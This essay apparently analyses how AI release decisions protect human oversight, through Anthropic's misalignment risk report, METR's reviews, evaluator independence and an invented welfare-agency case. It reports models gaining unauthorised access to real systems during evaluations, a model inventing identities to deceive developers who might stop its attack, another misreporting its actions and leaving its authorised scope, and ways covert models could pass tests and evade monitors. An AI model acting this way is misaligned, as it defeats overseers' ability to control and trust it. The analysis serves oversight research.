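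| 4. Unnoticed misalignment in particular situations will probably do little harm | Similar evidence, and the difficulty of causing a catastrophe | Researchers can easily miss behaviour with a rare trigger |
| 5. Safeguards will probably stop harm from known misalignment, or from the kind limited to particular situations | A model would need several attempts, and monitors would catch at least one | All the attempts may exploit the same gap |
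| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from unnoticed misalignment in many situations | Some of the same monitoring | Anthropic itself is less confident here |
| 7. The analysis covers the important pathways | Anthropic looked for others and listed eight | Nobody can check a pathway that nobody has thought of |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people would want to | A state or a determined insider might |

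Most of the other claims in the argument depend on the first, that the models lack strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Two of the other claims are that the models are probably not dangerously misaligned, and that safeguards will probably stop them if they are. Neither would protect against a model with strong covert capabilities, because it could behave well in the alignment assessment and then evade the monitors.

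Suppose that harmful models in the earlier test example can hide, so the test catches 20 per cent of them instead of 80. A model that passes then has a 4.5 per cent chance of being harmful, only slightly less than the 5 per cent chance it had before the test. A clean record is good evidence only if there is separate evidence that the model could not have faked it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that existing methods don't provide much of that separate evidence. One method tests what a model can do. Another is the auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Redwood says neither strongly supports the claim that companies would notice what a model was hiding. Anthropic concedes part of this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts its models may recognise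 tests more often, and understand its monitoring better, than researchers believe.

The claim that monitors will catch one of several attempts can also be put into numbers. If a monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches at least one in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A weak monitor can thus give fairly good protection against a model that keeps trying. But if all ten attempts use a route that nobody monitors, the chance of catching one is zero. Catching the tenth attempt also doesn't help if the first has already done irreversible damage.

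Anthropic had left some routes unmonitored. In several cybersecurity evaluations, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

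Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. The incidents happened in evaluations without the usual safeguards, so they don't directly refute the claim about safeguards in everyday use. They are still a good reason to ask for evidence that every route has a monitor, as well as evidence that the existing monitors work well.

Another part of the Risk Report contains a similar warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the company revealed a lot of alarming information it did not have to. But until Anthropic found the gap, anyone who relied on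 its February verdict was relying partly on a safeguard that was switched off.

### METR's review, and what both documents leave out

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can check its reasoning, such as whether two claims rely on the same assumption, but they can't confirm that a monitor catches what Anthropic reports it catches. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

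Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor edits after comments from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions. A veto can still distort what the public learns from reviews in general. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of various companies, six favourable and four critical, and the companies block two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, 75 per cent of them favourable, although only 60 per cent of the original ten were.

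METR had better terms for its November review of the report's section on automated research. It saw a private version of the report and other internal data, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. An assessor should give this agreement more weight than the earlier one, because METR had more evidence in which it could have found reasons to disagree.

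Neither the misalignment section nor METR's review of it provides evidence about society's capacity to oversee AI. Anthropic's eight pathways cover sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws that would help future models, escape from monitoring, and interference with other AI developers or governments. Interference with governments is the most relevant, but it involves a model acting against the people it works for. None of the eight covers an official who stops checking a helpful model. The part of the report on automated research discusses shifts of power within and between countries, but not whether courts or hospitals can still correct the models they use.

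METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has the same gap. It assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it excluded the indirect undermining of human control, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Limiting the scope of an evaluation is sensible, but readers should not apply a "low risk" finding from any of these documents to oversight in general.

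### Who does the checking

If developers have to prove something, somebody has to judge the proof. The proposals involve four kinds of checker, and each depends on somebody.

Evaluators paid by AI companies depend on those companies for income. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most obvious incentive to give a favorable result, but the evaluator still wants next year's contract. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from an industry-wide levy. The draft would also require evaluators to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but they would apparently have no such duty if they found a slow loss of oversight.

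**Embedded evaluators** depend on the company for access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares the idea to banking supervision, but Mother Jones objects that the evaluators are far less independent than bank examiners, since each company decides how much access to allow. Mowshowitz adds that companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. Still, giving evaluators access can do some good before they report anything, as when Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR.

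**Licensed verifiers** have more reason to be careful than evaluators who only have to register, because the government can withdraw their licence. But if companies can choose among licensed firms, they can look for the most lenient one. Verifiers also need a definite standard to check against, which auditors of online platforms lack.

**Public agencies** don't depend on a company for business and may have the power to compel disclosure. But they rely on the company's information and often on its former staff, and they answer to politicians who may want a particular result.

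All four would compete for the same few people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has raised money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and AI companies have trained many of the field's experts.

Measuring oversight requires a wider range of people. An association of radiologists or a court administration could plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, without knowing how to train a frontier model. These bodies depend less on AI companies than most evaluators do, but they may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass their own members.

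### The case against making developers prove safety

Opponents of placing the burden of proof on developers often say that nobody can prove a negative. No number of tests can establish that a model will never do serious damage, so a law that required such proof would amount to a ban on releasing models.

A sensible standard requires a probability below some limit, which developers can sometimes show. The objection becomes stronger as the limit gets stricter, because showing that a probability is very low takes millions of test runs. For oversight, however, much of what a developer has to prove is positive. For example, a trial can support the claim that radiologists using a model catch at least 80 per cent of its serious mistakes. The developer would still have to show that the result will last, but could do so by repeating the trial.

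Another objection is that companies may capture the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei has thought hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies, because they can afford the lawyers, to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out.

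Amodei's plan partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Regulatory capture is a danger whichever side bears the burden of proof. A captured agency can accept weak evidence if developers have to prove safety, but if the government has to prove danger, the agency need only do nothing, which is harder for outsiders to notice. Developers who have to prove safety must at least document their case, and a law can require them to publish most of it so that others can criticise the decision. Keeping companies liable for damage also lets courts intervene when the regulator has been too lenient.

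Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk assessments that a determined company couldn't satisfy on paper. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that describes what it really intends to do. A burden of proof achieves little if the developer can meet it with a well-written document, which is another reason to require measurements by someone other than the developer.

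The last objection is that precaution, meaning restricting a model before anyone has proved it dangerous, delays benefits. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) criticises seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Under the decision rule, someone who exaggerates L sets the limit too low and keeps useful models from people who need them. For example, hospitals can't use a model that helps them find cancers early while a regulator waits for more evidence.

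This objection is weaker against the decision rule, which counts benefits as B, than against a rule that ignores them. In the test example, the two sides also do not need to agree closely on L. If wrongly releasing a harmful model is between about 2.4 and 85 times as bad as wrongly withholding a harmless one, the best decision is to release a model that passes the test and withhold one that it flags. Only people whose estimates fall outside that range have reason to ignore the test.

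A developer that cites a model's benefits as a reason to release it should have to prove those as well. It could report, from a trial, how many cancers the model found that radiologists working alone had missed, and estimate how many more patients would benefit from its release in the months before the next round of tests. Without such figures, a claim of "benefits" is as vague as a claim of "catastrophe", and a regulator has no more reason to accept it.

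## Reaching a decision and keeping it reversible

Between full release and refusal, a developer or regulator can limit who gets a model, withhold some of its functions, expand access in stages or delay the launch.

| Option | What it protects best | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | The authority to stop the model; security against misuse | Dispersed power, because a few organisations get abilities that nobody else has; outsiders' information about the model |
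| Some functions withheld | Security against misuse of those functions | Reviewers' attention and skill, elections and the information environment, if the remaining functions can damage them |
| Staged expansion | The chance to measure damage before it spreads | The institutions that go first; anything that declines too slowly to show between stages |
| Delay | Time for testers, regulators and defenders to prepare | Everything, if nobody uses the time; oversight inside the company, if staff keep using the model |
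| Refusal | All shared properties, as far as outside use of this model threatens them | Oversight inside the company; any help the model would have given overseers |

Developers can withhold a function only if they can separate it from the rest of the model. They can train a filter to block requests for help with hacking, but they can't filter out the reliability that leads a caseworker to stop checking the model's work. Persuasion is also hard to withhold if the model writes well.

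A company that publishes a model's weights can't later switch to a more restricted release. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

A release that can be reversed is justified at a higher risk of serious damage than one that cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly withholding a harmless model forgoes 1 unit of benefit, and that wrongly releasing a harmful one through a public interface does 9 units of damage before the company withdraws it after six months. Release is then worthwhile if the chance of serious damage is below 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If the company instead publishes the weights, which it cannot withdraw, and the same damage continues for five years, the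 loss is 90 units and the limit falls to 1 ÷ 91, or about 1.1 per cent.

Releasing a model is only partly reversible, even if the model stays on the company's machines. People who have lost a skill by relying on the model will need much longer to recover it than the few hours the company needs to switch the model off.

### Four decisions in 2026

Security or the model's own behaviour determined all four decisions. Neither the companies nor the US government cited, as a reason at the time, any measurement of how well people outside the company could oversee the model.

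In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations could use it to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list that gave priority to companies and volunteers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people.

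Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this choice, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Outside testers examined hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) left out all pathways based on outside use, because the model was not generally available. That was reasonable when about 50 organisations had access, though even they could have reported whether their staff had time to check the flaws the model found. It became less reasonable as Anthropic added about 150 organisations and then, in October, opened three tiers of access to qualifying security teams.

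Officials did consider financial stability, another shared good. Ball reports in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called bank leaders together to discuss how Mythos might affect it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

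Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem.

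The published dispute was only about hackers, but the 18 days when the models were unavailable also gave customers a rare chance to see how well their staff could work without them.

OpenAI combined three of the options for GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's hacking ability. In September it released Astra first to selected organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group that included the US government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access to those functions once it was confident that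 Astra had "the right calibration".

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. For example, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When an automated monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may also have to review the action before it continues. This safeguard depends on whether users read what they approve. OpenAI's monitorability tests covered the monitors, not the users, and its safety overview gave no figures on whether users read the actions they review.

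The UK AI Security Institute's test addressed the question slightly more directly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers who might have stopped its attack. But the developers were simulated, so the test could not show how often real ones would have noticed. ZURB quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warning of "a race to the bottom on architectures", which would weaken oversight across the industry. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction before the release.

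OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, a few weeks before its planned launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had got better at finishing difficult tasks. The two results are probably connected, since a model trained to overcome obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle.

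Of the four decisions, this one did most to protect oversight, because false reports directly deprive users of information. But OpenAI's stated reasons concern how the model behaved, not how often users noticed a false report. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original news report didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

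### An assessment from start to finish

The model Heron and all figures about it are invented. Its developer wants to sell it to a national welfare agency through an interface the developer controls. Heron reads a claim for disability benefit, gathers the medical records and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves or changes.

The shared good at risk is the public's ability to notice and correct wrong decisions. The most likely threat is that caseworkers stop checking Heron's drafts because the drafts are usually right, and wrong refusals then reach people too ill to appeal.

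Before anyone used Heron, independent testers measured caseworkers' performance in 40 offices. Then 20 of the offices, chosen at random, used it for three months while the other 20 waited. The agency set the limits in advance. It chose 75 per cent for attention because its appeal panels could correct most of the remaining errors unless attention fell below about that rate.

| Component | Indicator | Baseline (invented) | Expected change (invented) | Limit (invented) | Quality of evidence (invented) | Result |
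|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Serious errors that staff find before claimants do | 70% | −2 points | At least 60% | Fair: 200 known errors, but none that everyone missed | Pass |
| Understanding | Planted errors caught without AI | 85% | −1 point | At least 80% | Good for three months, unknown after that | Pass |
| Time and attention | Planted errors caught in AI drafts at the normal workload | 82% | −12 points | At least 75% | Good: one planted error for each of 1,000 caseworkers | Fail |
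| Authority to stop or correct | Justified objections that change the outcome within a week | Not recorded | Unknown | At least 80% | None | No data |
| Independence | Checks on the model that don't rely on the developer's data or tools | Not recorded | Unknown | At least 50% | None | No data |

Sampling error could change a result that lies close to its limit. If a share s of n errors is caught, the 95 per cent range is roughly:

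s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

For attention, s is 0.70 and n is 1,000, so the range is 67 to 73 per cent, which is entirely below the limit. The ranges for information and understanding are entirely above their limits.

In the waiting offices, which kept the agency's older software, the share of errors caught in AI drafts fell from 82 to 80 per cent. Heron therefore accounts for about 10 of the 12 points lost.

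The developer can show that claims took four weeks instead of seven and that fewer decisions were wrong. The older software got 10 per cent of its drafts wrong and caseworkers missed 18 per cent of those errors, so 1.8 per cent of decisions were wrong. Heron gets only 5 per cent of its drafts wrong, so although caseworkers miss 30 per cent of those errors, only 1.5 per cent of decisions are wrong. But if a faulty update made 20 per cent of drafts wrong, 6 per cent of decisions would be wrong, compared with 3.6 per cent if caseworkers still checked as carefully as before.

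The developer then changes the design so that caseworkers record their own provisional decision before they see Heron's draft. In a second trial, they catch 79 per cent of the planted errors, with a range of 76 to 82, and claims take five weeks. The design now passes on attention, but the developer still has no data on authority or independence.

| Who bears the burden of proof | Original design | New design |
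|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that all five components stay within their limits | No release | No release until there are figures for authority and independence |
| The government must show that at least one component breaches its limit | No release | Full release |

Who bears the burden of proof doesn't affect the decision on the original design, because the evidence on attention is clear enough to settle it either way. It does determine the decision on the new design. A developer that bears the burden also has a practical problem, since nobody can record how the agency handles objections to Heron's drafts until some caseworkers are using Heron.

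The developer can instead prove a narrower claim, that using Heron in 20 offices for six months would do little damage that the agency couldn't undo. The trials support that claim. The agency therefore approves a staged expansion that starts with those offices, but it forbids the developer from publishing the weights.

### Conditions and triggers

An approval like this needs conditions that say in advance what will end it.

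| Indicator | How often | Trigger (invented) | Consequence | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught in Heron's drafts | Monthly, 400 errors | Fewer than 300 caught | No new offices; a retest with 1,000 errors within two weeks; Heron stops drafting if that result is below 75% | Head of the agency |
| Planted errors caught without AI | Every three months | Below 80% | Caseworkers decide one claim in five without Heron | Head of the agency |
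| Serious errors that staff find first | Every three months | Below 60% | Auditors re-examine a random sample of decisions | Agency's auditor |
| Justified objections acted on within a week | Monthly | Below 80%, or no figure after three months | No new offices | Welfare regulator |
| Checks that don't rely on the developer | Every three months | Below 50%, or no figure after three months | No new offices | Welfare regulator |

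The testers should send each result to the agency, the regulator and the developer at the same time, so that none of the three can hold back a bad one. The contract should require the developer to switch Heron off within a day of being ordered to.

A contract may be the only basis for ordering a suspension. Anthropic's draft federal law would explicitly bar any department, agency or officer other than a federal judge from ordering one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Under that law, a welfare regulator would have no power of its own to suspend Heron, even if its tests showed that caseworkers had stopped checking.

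The conditions should also say how Heron can return. For example, the agency could let it draft again once caseworkers catch at least 79 per cent of 1,000 planted errors. In June, Anthropic received a letter that didn't explain the problem in detail, and had to work out what would satisfy the government.

The agency must also be able to cope with suddenly losing the model, since Anthropic's customers had no notice in June. Each office could work without Heron for one day a month and record how many claims it completes. If the backlog from that day takes more than a week to clear, the office has too few caseworkers trained to handle claims without Heron.

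### How long a decline can go unnoticed

With the new design, caseworkers should catch about 316 of the 400 errors planted each month. That number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 8. The trigger of 300 is about two standard deviations below the expected result, so chance alone will rarely set it off.

If the chance of an alarm in any month is q, the average wait for one is 1 ÷ q months. The table assumes a sudden, lasting fall. The agency handles 100,000 claims a month and Heron gets 5,000 of them wrong, so each percentage point lost lets through another 50 wrong decisions a month. All the figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

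| Fall in the share caught | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait | Months until an alarm is 90% likely | Extra wrong decisions during the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | About 4 years (a false alarm) | – | – |
| 2 points, to 77% | 16% | 6.4 months | 14 | About 640 |
| 4 points, to 75% | 48% | 2.1 months | 4 | About 420 |
| 6 points, to 73% | 80% | 1.2 months | 2 | About 375 |

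The smallest fall does the most damage because it goes unnoticed for much longer. With 1,600 planted errors a month instead of 400, the agency could raise the trigger to about 77 per cent without causing more false alarms, and the average time to detect a two-point fall would drop to about two months.

Skill usually declines gradually. If the share caught falls by one point a month, it reaches the limit of 75 per cent in the fourth month. The chance of an alarm is about 71 per cent by then and 90 per cent by the fifth month. The agency would probably learn of the decline at about the time it became unacceptable, which is a good reason to stop adding offices at the first alarm rather than wait for the retest.

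Records have to be kept for at least as long as a decline can go unnoticed. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That may be long enough to catch a hacker, but an agency that wants to trace a two-point fall to its cause should keep its test results and decision records for at least 14 months.

### Common faults and how to spot them

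Nobody seems to have counted the faults in published assessments, but these recur in the cases and methods discussed so far.

| Fault | Sign that a reader can look for |
|---|---|
| The assessor tested only the model | No human reviewer took part in any test |
| The assessor ignored outside use because access was limited at first | An exclusion with no date for reconsidering it |
| The assessment came too late to affect the decision | A date later than the first customer's access |
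| The baseline flatters the release | The only comparison is with the previous model, or with what rivals might do |
| Good results hide a bad one | One overall score for oversight |
| Missing data count as good news | "No evidence of harm", without the number of people tested |
| A clean result counts as proof of safety | Zero failures, without the number of runs |
| Outsiders can't check the result | Tests without names, methods or pass marks |
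| The assessor counts a safeguard that doesn't exist yet | Promises about what the developer will do, with no test of whether it works |
| A trigger has no effect | No named person who must act, or no deadline |

The Mythos Preview documents are unusually detailed, but they have two of these faults. Anthropic excluded outside use from its alignment assessment, and it published its risk analysis on 7 April, several weeks after many partners had started using the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's policy called for a risk discussion sooner.

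But Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. Late in its evaluation, it discovered that it might be underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. A long assessment in which the developer reports no mistakes is more suspect.
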